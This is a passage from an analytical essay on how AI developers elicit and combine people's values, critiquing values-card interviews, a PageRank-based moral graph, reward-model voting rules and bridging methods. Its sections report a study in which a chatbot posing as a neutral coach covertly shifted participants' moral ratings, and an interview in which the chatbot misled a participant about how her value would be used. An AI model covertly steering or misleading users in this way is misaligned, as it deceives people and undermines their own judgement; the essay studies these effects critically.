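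Some of the later questions were leading. The chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values. She said yes to both in almost the same words, as most devout Christians probably would.

The card that followed, "Religious Adherence", included feelings of "loyalty and blessing", though she had mentioned neither. The software reused existing cards that seemed to match, so it may have written those words for someone else.

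As described earlier, she approved the card only for fellow Christians. The chatbot had just invited her to suggest changes, but it never added that condition. Instead, it told her that ChatGPT would respect other users' religions too, which was what she objected to.

Its assurance that the card wouldn't guide interactions with all users was misleading, because her value went into the moral graph, the trial's shared target for training. The moral graph is a network of values cards in which an arrow means participants judged one value wiser than another in a given context.

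This is only one reading of one transcript, and a more charitable reading is possible. Klingefjord and colleagues present the interview as successfully uncovering what the interviewee cares about, and call the resulting card "a substantial reduction in ideology". Her first sentence was about doing what Jesus would want, so she arguably led with religious adherence, and her opposition to killing may follow from it. Her condition also makes no difference to the scenario, because the girl asking for advice is a Christian. Since the graph stores contexts separately from cards, it could in principle limit a card to Christian users.

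This reading explains the card's title well, but it explains less well why the card leaves out her belief that abortion kills someone, which she had stated twice. The graph was also unlikely to preserve her condition, because a language model wrote the contexts from the scenarios, not from what participants said.

The interview probably isn't typical either. It began with the answer about abortion that a language model had rated the most ideological, which made the chatbot's task unusually hard. We can't tell from one transcript how often paraphrases went wrong in the other interviews.

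### Accepting an answer you never gave

The participant objected to only one part of the card. An experiment with a trick clipboard suggests that people can miss much larger errors. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. Some rated abstract principles, and others rated statements about current issues.

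Some of the statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants turned the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing different statements beside the ratings they had already given. Two of the statements they then read aloud were now the opposite of the ones they had rated. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter restated this view as a question, beginning "so you do agree that", and asked for an explanation.

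Participants corrected fewer than half of the reversed statements, even counting the times they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once, according to three raters who judged the transcripts without knowing the original answers.

The reversals these people accepted moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points, so indifference alone doesn't explain why they accepted them. People with more extreme ratings noticed more often, but even those whose original answer was at the very end of the scale missed nearly a third of the reversals. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general noticed no more often than others.

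This matters for the 2024 trial, in which 95% of participants felt that their card represented them well. Whether approval is good evidence that a card is accurate depends on how often people would also approve a wrong one. Suppose 100 cards are accurate and 100 are not, and people approve 95% of the accurate cards and 50% of the inaccurate ones. Then only 95 of the 145 approved cards, or 66%, would be accurate. If people approved just 10% of the inaccurate cards, 90% of the approved cards would be accurate. The trial didn't measure how often people approve wrong cards, so we can't tell from its 95% approval rate how likely an approved card is to be accurate.

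People may well do better with a values card. Hall's participants had little reason to doubt what looked like their own written answers. A card is openly someone else's summary, and the chatbot asks for corrections. *Magic on the Menu* also notes that the original experiment, in which people explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected, works better with a live experimenter than on a screen.

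But mistakes in a card are usually subtler than a complete reversal. A missing belief is especially easy to overlook because nothing on the card looks wrong.

A participant who approves an inaccurate card might also change to match it. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people who don't notice that their chosen option was swapped for another can come to like the new option more right after the swap. Similarly, a participant who wrongly accepts "loyalty" as one of her values might then start to look for it.

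### A chatbot that tries to persuade

Nobody argued for the reversed view in the clipboard experiment, but Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested what happens when a chatbot tries to change someone's mind without saying so. Their results cover 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. Each person rated, from 1 to 9, how immoral eight actions were, such as a manager promoting a relative who is bad at the job.

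After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the action and tried to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for a stricter view if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. In the other four rounds, a different chatbot talked about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated each action again right after the conversation, and 47 of them rated the actions once more about two weeks later.

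| Condition | First rating | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The persuasive chatbot behaved much like an ordinary interviewer. Its instructions described it as an empathetic coach "with neutral position". It had to restate the event, ask for the participant's reasons, offer comparisons, summarise where they agreed, and end each turn with a question. It mostly used questions to raise considerations that suited its goal, such as irreversible harm or pressure on the wrongdoer. An interviewer can therefore steer people without asserting anything they could object to.

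Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the influence. This is plausible but goes a little beyond the evidence, because they don't report asking participants whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds, and being convincing about pets is quite different from being convincing about nepotism.

### Persuasion or regression to the mean?

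The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, so its influence would look just like regression to the mean. An unusually high rating is often partly due to chance, so the same person will tend to give a lower one next time even if nobody says anything, and unusually low ratings tend to rise for the same reason.

The neutral condition as a whole is an inadequate comparison, because it mixes high and low ratings, whose movements towards the middle can cancel out. Teng and colleagues therefore split the neutral ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below. Straight after the conversation, ratings had moved in the persuasion condition but not in the matching neutral one. The evidence was fairly strong for stricter judgements (p = 0.008) and only just significant for more lenient ones (p = 0.045), so the immediate change was probably more than a drift towards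 the middle.

The evidence that the change lasted is weaker. Over the next two weeks, high ratings in the neutral condition fell significantly, while ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion persisted, but it could also mean that the neutral ratings were falling toward the level of the lowered ones. Comparing the total change from first rating to last in both groups would help distinguish these explanations, but they don't report that comparison.

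The overall index of persuasion doesn't separate lasting persuasion from regression to the mean either. After two weeks, it averaged 0.158 in the persuasion condition and 0.030 in the neutral one. In the persuasion condition, the index counts any movement in the chatbot's direction as positive, including regression. In the neutral condition, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, so regression from high and low starting scores cancels out. The two averages would probably differ somewhat even if the chatbot had no lasting effect, though it may well have had one.

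### What ordinary interviews do

Teng and colleagues' experiment shows how much a chatbot can change people's ratings in five minutes when it tries to, but not how much an ordinary interviewer changes them. Klingefjord and colleagues' chatbot, for example, had no instructions to make anyone stricter or more lenient. Adding a third chatbot that discussed the same actions without trying to change the ratings would have shown more about ordinary interviews. Without that comparison, the experiment can't rule out that some of the immediate change came from thinking about the action for five minutes, which could moderate anyone's first reaction.

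Some evidence suggests that an interview can change opinions even when nobody intends it to. In an experiment described in Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), chatbots interviewed people about political topics. Participants gave richer answers than people do in traditional surveys, but explaining their reasoning also seemed to polarise their opinions slightly. A person who lists three reasons for a view may come away more convinced of it. If so, even a perfectly neutral interviewer would affect the answer, though a slight effect is much less worrying than a shift of more than a point on a nine-point scale.

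### Human and AI interviewers

Most comparisons between human and AI interviewers assess the quality of the interview. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2024) randomly assigned students to a human or an AI interviewer, with the same questions about politics, and found that the AI produced data of comparable quality. Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) built a platform for AI-led interviews. Sociology PhD students judged its interviews comparable to those of an average human expert using the same chat interface, according to the London School of Economics, where both researchers work (LSE, 2025). These results are encouraging, but a transcript can be detailed and well organised even if the interviewer suggested the ideas in it.

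Chopra and Haaland (2025), in *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI*, give a more direct reason to trust what people tell an AI interviewer. Their chatbot interviewed 381 people for about half an hour each about why they didn't invest in the stock market. Nine months later, 266 of them returned for a survey that included choices with real stakes, such as how much they would pay for an investment course. The researchers report that the interviews predicted economic behaviour half a year later, which would be unlikely if the chatbot had invented people's reasons. But the study had no human-led interviews for comparison. Its only experiment asked another 499 people whether they would be willing to take part in such interviews.

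An AI interviewer might reduce one kind of influence, the wish to make a good impression. Jaravel told Fast Company Middle East that half of respondents would prefer an AI for a similar interview, while about 15% would prefer a human. He said the reason was that they didn't feel judged.

How much people disclose also depends on who they believe is interviewing them. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports that people opened up more to a chatbot when it was introduced as human, though the effects were not dramatic. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that the AI outperformed humans only when it was labeled as human. So a person might feel less judged by a machine but also less inclined to confide in it. Developers shouldn't lie about who is asking,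 so they have to accept whatever effect the honest label has.

The bigger difference may be that human interviewers vary. If ten people conduct the interviews, one may steer participants towards religion and another away from it, and some of their influence will average out. A single language model that interviews 500 people may steer them all the same way. Interviewing more people wouldn't correct this, and the model's influence would look like agreement among the participants.

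### Ratings are open to influence too

Someone who rates chatbot answers doesn't have to approve a summary of their values, but how a question is asked can still affect the rating, as Slovic's road safety example shows. The rating software can also influence people by questioning some answers and not others.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-SCALE*, asked people in the United States and United Kingdom to rate from 1 to 5 how morally acceptable various actions were, given a picture of the situation. A language model that can interpret images rated the same actions. If its rating differed from the person's by at least one point, the software asked the person to confirm their answer. This happened for 5,284 of the 21,977 actions, and people changed their rating for 366 of those (6.9%).

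That is a small effect, and much of it may not be due to the model. Some people will have noticed a mistake, and people often change a rating when they see the same item twice. But because the software asked people to confirm only ratings that differed from the model's, even honest corrections could pull the data slightly towards the model's ratings. To measure the effect, the researchers would have needed to ask people to confirm some ratings at random, including ones that matched. They do report that leaving out the ratings people had to confirm barely changes their overall measure of how well models rank the actions.

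This 6.9% and the 69% in the clipboard experiment measure different things, so we can't conclude from them that ratings are ten times safer than interviews. The MM-SCALE software asked people to reconsider an answer they had given, while Hall and colleagues showed people an answer they hadn't given. Raters might be just as easy to fool if the software displayed the wrong rating and asked them to explain it.

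### Safeguards and how to test them

One safeguard is a neutral script with fixed follow-up questions, which stops the interviewer from pursuing whichever part of an answer is easiest to turn into a card. Moderators in deliberative polls follow similar rules against revealing their own views. But adaptive questions uncover more of what people care about, as Deng and colleagues found with homeowners. The studies that compared fixed with adaptive questions measured how well the answers predicted choices, not whether the questions influenced the answers.

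The survey experiment *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* shows how a researcher could isolate the effect of particular interviewing steps. One group received no follow-ups, another was asked to confirm an answer, and a third was asked to elaborate or stay on topic. A similar experiment with values cards could give some participants a paraphrase after every answer and others none until the end. If the two groups ended up with noticeably different values, the paraphrases would be a likely cause.

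Varying the interviewer would test for biases that a single script or model applies to everyone. Suppose a developer randomly assigns 250 people to each of two language models, and 30% of one group but only 15% of the other get cards about autonomy. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for that difference, so at least one of the models must be influencing the answers. The 2024 trial used only GPT-4. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that its biases could affect the stories participants read when comparing values, but they don't raise the same concern about the interviews. The MM-SCALE researchers say they didn't try a different model either.

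An easier check needs no new participants. For each line on a card, a reader of the transcript could mark whether the participant or the interviewer first raised the idea. In the published interview, religious guidance would be marked as the participant's idea and "loyalty and blessing" as the interviewer's. The reader could also list what the participant said more than once and check whether it reached the card, which would have caught the missing belief about killing. An idea the interviewer raised first isn't necessarily wrong, since a good question can remind people of something they had forgotten. But a developer could treat those lines with more caution, or ask about them again in a different way.

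Showing participants deliberately wrong values cards would most directly test whether their approval is evidence that a card is accurate. After an interview, the software could show some participants their real card and others a card with one change, such as a missing condition, an added criterion or a line from a stranger's card. Hall and colleagues have done something similar with survey answers, but I know of no equivalent for values cards.

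The comparison would supply the missing number in the calculation about approvals and show which kinds of error people catch. The researchers would have to tell participants about the change afterwards and keep the altered cards out of the training data. They should also check that people reject the false line once they know about it, because some may have started to believe it.

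## How many people's answers are combined

Even if every values card were accurate, a developer would still have to combine hundreds of people's values to train one chatbot. With pairwise ratings, the formula that trains the reward model combines people's answers automatically, so a developer can overlook this step.

### What a reward model does with disagreement

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single score, as if all raters were trying to measure the same thing and sometimes made mistakes. If they want different things, the score has to favour some raters over others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that with unlimited comparisons the model ranks answers in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the other answers.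 The proof covers anything that influences ratings but isn't part of the reward model's input, including who the rater is.

Suppose 100 people rank three replies to the girl considering an abortion. One reply tells her how to find a clinic, one suggests talking to an aunt she trusts, and one suggests talking to her pastor. Fifty-five people put the clinic first, the aunt second, and the pastor third. The other 45 put the aunt first, the pastor second, and the clinic third.

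| Reply | Share who prefer it to each of the others | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 55% (to aunt), 55% (to pastor) | 55% |
| Aunt | 45% (to clinic), 100% (to pastor) | 72.5% |
| Pastor | 45% (to clinic), 0% (to aunt) | 22.5% |

The reward model will score the aunt reply highest, although most people prefer the clinic reply. That may be a good outcome, since everyone ranks the aunt reply first or second. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Borda count as favouring a compromise that no group strongly objects to. Critics have long complained that it also favours bland answers.

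But the aunt reply wins only because the pastor reply, which nobody ranked first, was included. Without the pastor reply, the clinic reply wins 55 to 45. Including a slightly clumsier version of the aunt reply instead would also have made the aunt reply win. Language models produce many near-duplicates like this, so the result can depend on how many paraphrases are in the sample. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives an answer less weight if many others resemble it, but someone still has to decide which answers count as similar.

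Raters can also gain by misreporting what they want. If the 55 people pretend to prefer the pastor reply to the aunt reply, the aunt's score drops to 45% and the pastor's rises to 50%, so the clinic reply wins with 55%.

How a developer prepares the data can also change the winner. Some developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before training. The clinic reply would then come first, because it beats both of the others. This amounts to using a different voting rule, Copeland, which ranks answers by how many of these contests they win. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents training formulas that let developers choose Copeland or another rule deliberately.

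These results assume that each answer's score can take any value. But a real reward model has to score answers that nobody has rated, so its scores depend on one another. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that this dependence can make a simple reward model rank one answer above another even when every rater preferred the second. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), reweighting the training formula can prevent this.

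### Strong preferences and hidden groups

None of these rules accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US scheme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose mentioning the grant takes one point of benefit from each of 80 well-off students and gives ten points to each of 20 poorer students. Mentioning it would produce a net benefit of 120 points but lose a vote 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no training method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because mild and strong preferences produce the same data.

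Asking each person for a little more can help a developer work out what types of rater there are and how common each type is. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater are enough under certain assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a less optimistic result, that this requires rankings of three or more answers. The two results presumably rest on different assumptions. Either way, the developer has to record which answers came from the same person.

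A reward model can also give each answer a range of scores, which is wide where raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's HH dataset, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness, without giving the model labels for which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy about helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Keeping some of the disagreement can therefore be useful, but these raters differed in which question they were answering, which is a much simpler difference than one in values.

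### When majorities go in a circle

Sometimes there is no majority view to find. Suppose three equally large groups rank a frank reply, a comforting reply and a brief reply as follows:

- frank, comforting, brief
- comforting, brief, frank
- brief, frank, comforting

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. For example, two-thirds of people might prefer a frank reply to a comforting one, two-thirds a comforting reply to a brief one, and two-thirds a brief reply to a frank one. A single score for each reply can't represent these majority preferences.

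One solution is to choose the reply by lottery. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that sets the odds so that no single reply or other set of odds would beat the lottery on average. Here it would give each reply a third of the time. On one standard measure of total benefit, it also gives the best possible guarantee against a very bad result. But it randomises only when no reply beats all the others. In the abortion example, it would always give the clinic reply, which 45 people ranked last. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead proposes that a model's behaviour should reflect groups in proportion to their size, which would give those 45 people a share of the influence.

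### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues think collecting more information than votes contain would solve such problems, an idea they take from the economist Amartya Sen. They ask people how values relate to each other. By their definition, a person considers one value wiser than another in a given context if, once they have learned to choose by the first, they no longer need the second. The first value might clarify what was important about the second, or balance it against other things that matter.

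Most people don't use the word "wiser" in this way, so the 2024 trial used stories to convey the idea. One pair of cards about the boy who won't do his homework was "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity". GPT-4 first identified what both values were really about, which was a sense of achievement and personal growth. It then worked out what the second value clarified about the first and how each item on the first card would change. Finally, it wrote a story about a narrator who used to push through routines and felt exhausted. After chatting with a friend about astronomy, the narrator spent hours reading about it and found that discipline was unnecessary.

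Each participant read three such stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If most participants agreed, the graph gained an arrow from the old value to the new one. The arrow applied only in a stated context, here "when motivation is an issue".

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier account of the trial, describes a stricter rule. The researchers dropped an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were too scattered. Of the 71 possible arrows with enough votes, they dropped only two for disagreement about direction. The 2024 paper reports 100 arrows in the final graph, which therefore probably includes some with fewer votes.

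The number of votes behind each arrow matters. Five hundred people reading three stories each could make at most 1,500 judgements, or an average of 15 for each of the 100 arrows.

### How PageRank picks a winner

To find the winning values in each context, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. PageRank models a reader who moves from card to card. At each step, the reader has an 85% chance of following an arrow from the current card and a 15% chance of jumping to a card at random. If the card has no outgoing arrow, the reader always jumps at random. A card's score is the share of time the reader spends on it in the long run.

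Suppose participants judged card A wiser than cards B, E and F, and card D wiser than A. Then B, E and F each point to A, and A points to D.

1. No arrows point to B, E or F, so the reader reaches them only by random jumps. Call the score of each one *b*.
2. A gets *b* from random jumps and 85% of the scores of B, E and F, which makes 3.55*b*.
3. D gets *b* from random jumps and 85% of A's score, which makes about 4.02*b*.
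4. The five scores add up to about 10.57*b*. They must total 1, so *b* is about 0.095, A scores 0.336 and D scores 0.380.

D wins even though it has only one direct arrow and A has three. This makes sense if the people who preferred A to the other three cards would also accept the later step from A to D. Klingefjord and colleagues compare the method to filling an unusual job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the chain of referrals, whereas a plain vote would probably choose someone well known.

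The drawback is that a single arrow can change the scores a lot. Without the arrow from A to D, D's score would fall to 0.132, level with B, E and F, and A's would rise to 0.470. If eight of 15 participants had supported that arrow, plain PageRank would give it the same weight as a unanimous one, even though one person changing their mind would be enough to remove it.

PageRank also ranks cards that nobody has compared. Participants agreed that neither curiosity nor a healthy family environment was the wiser value, because moving between them would be a change of focus. Klingefjord and colleagues say the graph contains no recommendation in such cases. But if both cards appear in the same context, PageRank will usually give one a higher score.

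### What the 2024 trial found

The final graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and one small cycle, which the researchers ignored when they combined the results. They showed participants their own card beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. Eighty-nine percent said their card's position was fair, which is encouraging because many of them had lost a vote. An appendix to the paper describes the 89% as people who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. That claim is stronger than the survey question supports, because someone can accept a result as fair and still prefer their own value.

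Klingefjord and colleagues also wanted to know whether expertise could be identified from the graph without anyone appointing experts. A language model identified 60 conversations about abortion in which the participant mentioned having or considering one. These conversations produced 20 different values, and the most common was "Informed Autonomy", at 22%. As more people took part, this value rose to the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes.

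That is how the method should work, but it is only one value in one scenario. Seventy-eight percent of those 60 conversations led to something else. The woman in the published interview would probably count as an expert too, because she recalled a time when she would have had an abortion. Her card, "Religious Adherence", lost to "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasises a person's own conscience and relationship with their faith. To test whether the graph favours experts, the researchers would need to decide in advance who counts as an expert and follow all of those people's values in many scenarios.

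The two comparison exercises on Polis also started from different material. One repeated Anthropic's exercise in writing chatbot principles with help from the public. The other asked the abortion question and began with 25 opening messages from the 2024 trial. Participants rated the interview and graph more highly than Polis, but the Polis participants judged raw opening messages, while the trial's participants saw cards that GPT-4 had written after a conversation. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the advantage came from the graph. To test that, one group could vote on finished cards in the usual way while another built a graph from the same cards.

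A graph built from three scenarios is useful only if its values apply to other situations. Participants selected cards from their own scenario and from the others at nearly the same rate (38.2% and 38.3%). This could mean that the values are general, such as finding out what someone already knows before advising them, or that they are too vague for anyone to object to. Some cards had also already proved widely acceptable, because the software drew from the 12 most popular cards as well as the 12 newest. To tell general values from vague ones, researchers could give several people the same card and two replies to a new question, and ask which reply follows the card. People should usually agree if the value is general, and much less often if it is vague.

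### Does "wiser" mean anything more than "preferred"?

Klingefjord and colleagues wrote the stories to suggest a gain in wisdom in their sense, but they admit that participants may not have used the word that way. "Wiser" is a compliment, so a participant who likes curiosity more than discipline might well call the narrator wiser. Under the paper's definition, "wiser" would mean that the narrator no longer needs discipline. Many parents would call the astronomy enthusiast wiser and still think a child needs some discipline to learn his times tables.

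Researchers could check what the arrows represent by asking three groups different questions: who became wiser, which value they prefer, and whether the narrator still needs the old value. If the first two groups gave nearly the same answers and the third didn't, the arrows would mostly represent preferences.

### Do the stories create the agreement?

GPT-4 chose which value each narrator would move to and was told to make the change seem like a plausible gain in wisdom. An equally persuasive story could go the other way. For example, a man might follow every new interest, finish nothing, and then discover that a daily routine lets him do what he loves. If participants also thought he had become wiser, their answers would reflect the storytelling more than the values. Klingefjord and colleagues don't report a test with reversed stories. They dropped few arrows for disagreement, but this is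 hard to interpret because one-sided stories could also produce agreement.

They suggest eventually replacing the model's stories with real ones from participants' conversations. They also defend stories as a way for people to learn from one another's reasoning, as they do in a deliberative poll. After the process, 70% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values. But people in a deliberative poll hear arguments on both sides, and each of these stories supports only one.

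### Can arrows be chained together?

PageRank treats an arrow from B to A and another from A to D as support for D over B. But as in the example of the frank, comforting and brief replies, a majority can approve each step while a majority rejects the direct move from the first option to the last. Klingefjord and colleagues say that their survey supports chaining for at least one step. However, the survey asked people whether their own card was in a fair position, not whether the wisest of the three cards was wiser than the least wise.

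The near absence of cycles is some evidence that people's answers are consistent, but not much, because the graph has so few arrows. There are 3,570 possible pairs among 85 cards, and the 100 arrows join fewer than 3% of them. On average, 100 arrows with random positions and directions would form about one cycle of three or four cards. Longer cycles could also appear, and the real arrows cluster among related cards, which makes cycles more likely. Researchers could test consistency by writing a story that goes straight from B to D and seeing whether people still approve.

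### Can merging cards decide the winner?

The software merged cards that seemed to express the same value, and this could affect which value wins. Suppose A has arrows from three cards, another card, G, has arrows from two, and there are no other arrows, so A scores higher. If GPT-4 classifies the three cards pointing to A as expressing the same value, A is left with one arrow and G wins, although nobody has changed a vote. This resembles the problem of near-duplicate answers in a Borda count.

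Klingefjord and colleagues could reply that merging is meant to prevent this problem, since otherwise a value could gain arrows just by beating several versions of the same rival. The 95% of participants who felt well represented by their merged card judged only that card, not the effect of merging on the ranking. Rerunning the merging with a stricter and a looser standard would be easy and would show whether the same values win. If they don't, a developer shouldn't trust the ranking much.

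### Has anyone trained a model on a moral graph?

Nobody appears to have published a model trained on a moral graph built from people's votes. The 2024 paper leaves training for later work. It includes a conversation in which GPT-4 looked up suitable cards before each reply to one of the researchers, who played a worried parent. This shows that a chatbot can use the cards, but not that other users would like the result.

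According to the paper, the researchers were training a model on a larger graph. In the funding proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to train an open model on synthetic data and have crowd workers evaluate it. The project's final report contains no results. The Meaning Alignment Institute has also listed a model based on a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" as a work in progress.

The closest published model is the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The institute trained it on artificial conversations in which software had chosen the attentional policies. The model marks the parts of its answer that reflect each policy, so users can see what it was supposed to attend to. But its documentation doesn't mention a moral graph, so it is a test of the cards' format and not of the method of combining them. In 2025, Edelman and colleagues still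 listed it as an open question whether the method could work for larger and more diverse populations.

### What other methods keep and lose

| Method | Result | Disagreement it keeps | Disagreement it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ratings | One score per answer | None | Who disagreed, why and how strongly |
| Lottery | Odds for each answer | Cycles with no overall winner | Minority views when one answer beats all the others |
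| Moral graph | Values joined by arrows | Pairs that people couldn't agree to rank | Votes against an arrow, and beliefs left off the cards |
| Bridging | Statements with support across groups | A map of where groups differ, if published | Views that only one group holds |
| Habermas Machine | A written group statement | Dissent that the statement includes | Dissent that it smooths over |
| Separate value profiles | Several sets of values | Differences between groups | Differences within each group |

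Bridging gives more weight to statements supported by people who usually disagree. Suppose one group has 70 people and another has 30. Statement A has support from 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one, or 69 people in all. Statement B has support from 60% of each group, or 60 people. A simple vote picks A. A bridging method might multiply the two groups' support, which gives 0.18 for A and 0.36 for B, so B wins. Polis and the Community Notes feature on X, formerly Twitter, use versions of this idea.

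Klingefjord and colleagues object that bridging often selects vague statements. For example, one principle from Anthropic's exercise was that the chatbot should choose the response with "the most good qualities". Their deeper objection is that bridging finds the "fat middle" of wisdom, whereas they want its "forward edge". A woman who has faced a decision about abortion may have learned something few others have considered, and a search for common ground could overlook it.

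This is a good argument for letting people hear her reasons before they vote, but a weaker one for the graph, because her value also needs majority support there before it gets an arrow. The graph does have the advantage that people read a case for her value before judging it, but a Polis exercise could present reasons too.

The Meaning Alignment Institute says its graph bridges political divides without any special mathematics. It found cases in which a Republican and a Democrat had chosen different values but agreed that a third was wiser than either. With 500 participants, though, some such pairs would occur by chance. Evidence that a majority of each party supported each arrow in the graph would be more convincing.

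The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Science* in 2024, combines a small group's opinions into one statement. Each member writes down a view on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings to choose a draft, with a voting rule that can pick a winner even when majorities form a cycle. Members criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it. In the experiments, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators somewhat more than half the time.

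A statement can describe a disagreement in a way that a score can't, for instance that most members would leave the decision to the girl but some believe abortion kills a child. Such a statement could have preserved the belief that the "Religious Adherence" card leaves out. But people can agree on how to describe their disagreement without settling what the chatbot should do about it. The method also depends on a model's guesses about how people would vote, although people can correct the draft afterwards.

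Developers could also keep several value profiles and let users choose between them. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest separate models or voting as possible responses to a cycle in the graph. Otherwise, the institute wants a single model that people of all political views consider wise, partly because it fears that many differently trained models would compete harmfully. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that dividing up the voters doesn't in itself solve the problems of combining their answers. Christians disagree about abortion, so someone would still have to decide what goes into a Christian profile.

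Separate profiles also work only if people accept others having a different chatbot. A Christian profile could include the condition that the woman in the published interview insisted on, but profiles for Muslims and Buddhists would encourage them in their own faiths, which she objected to.
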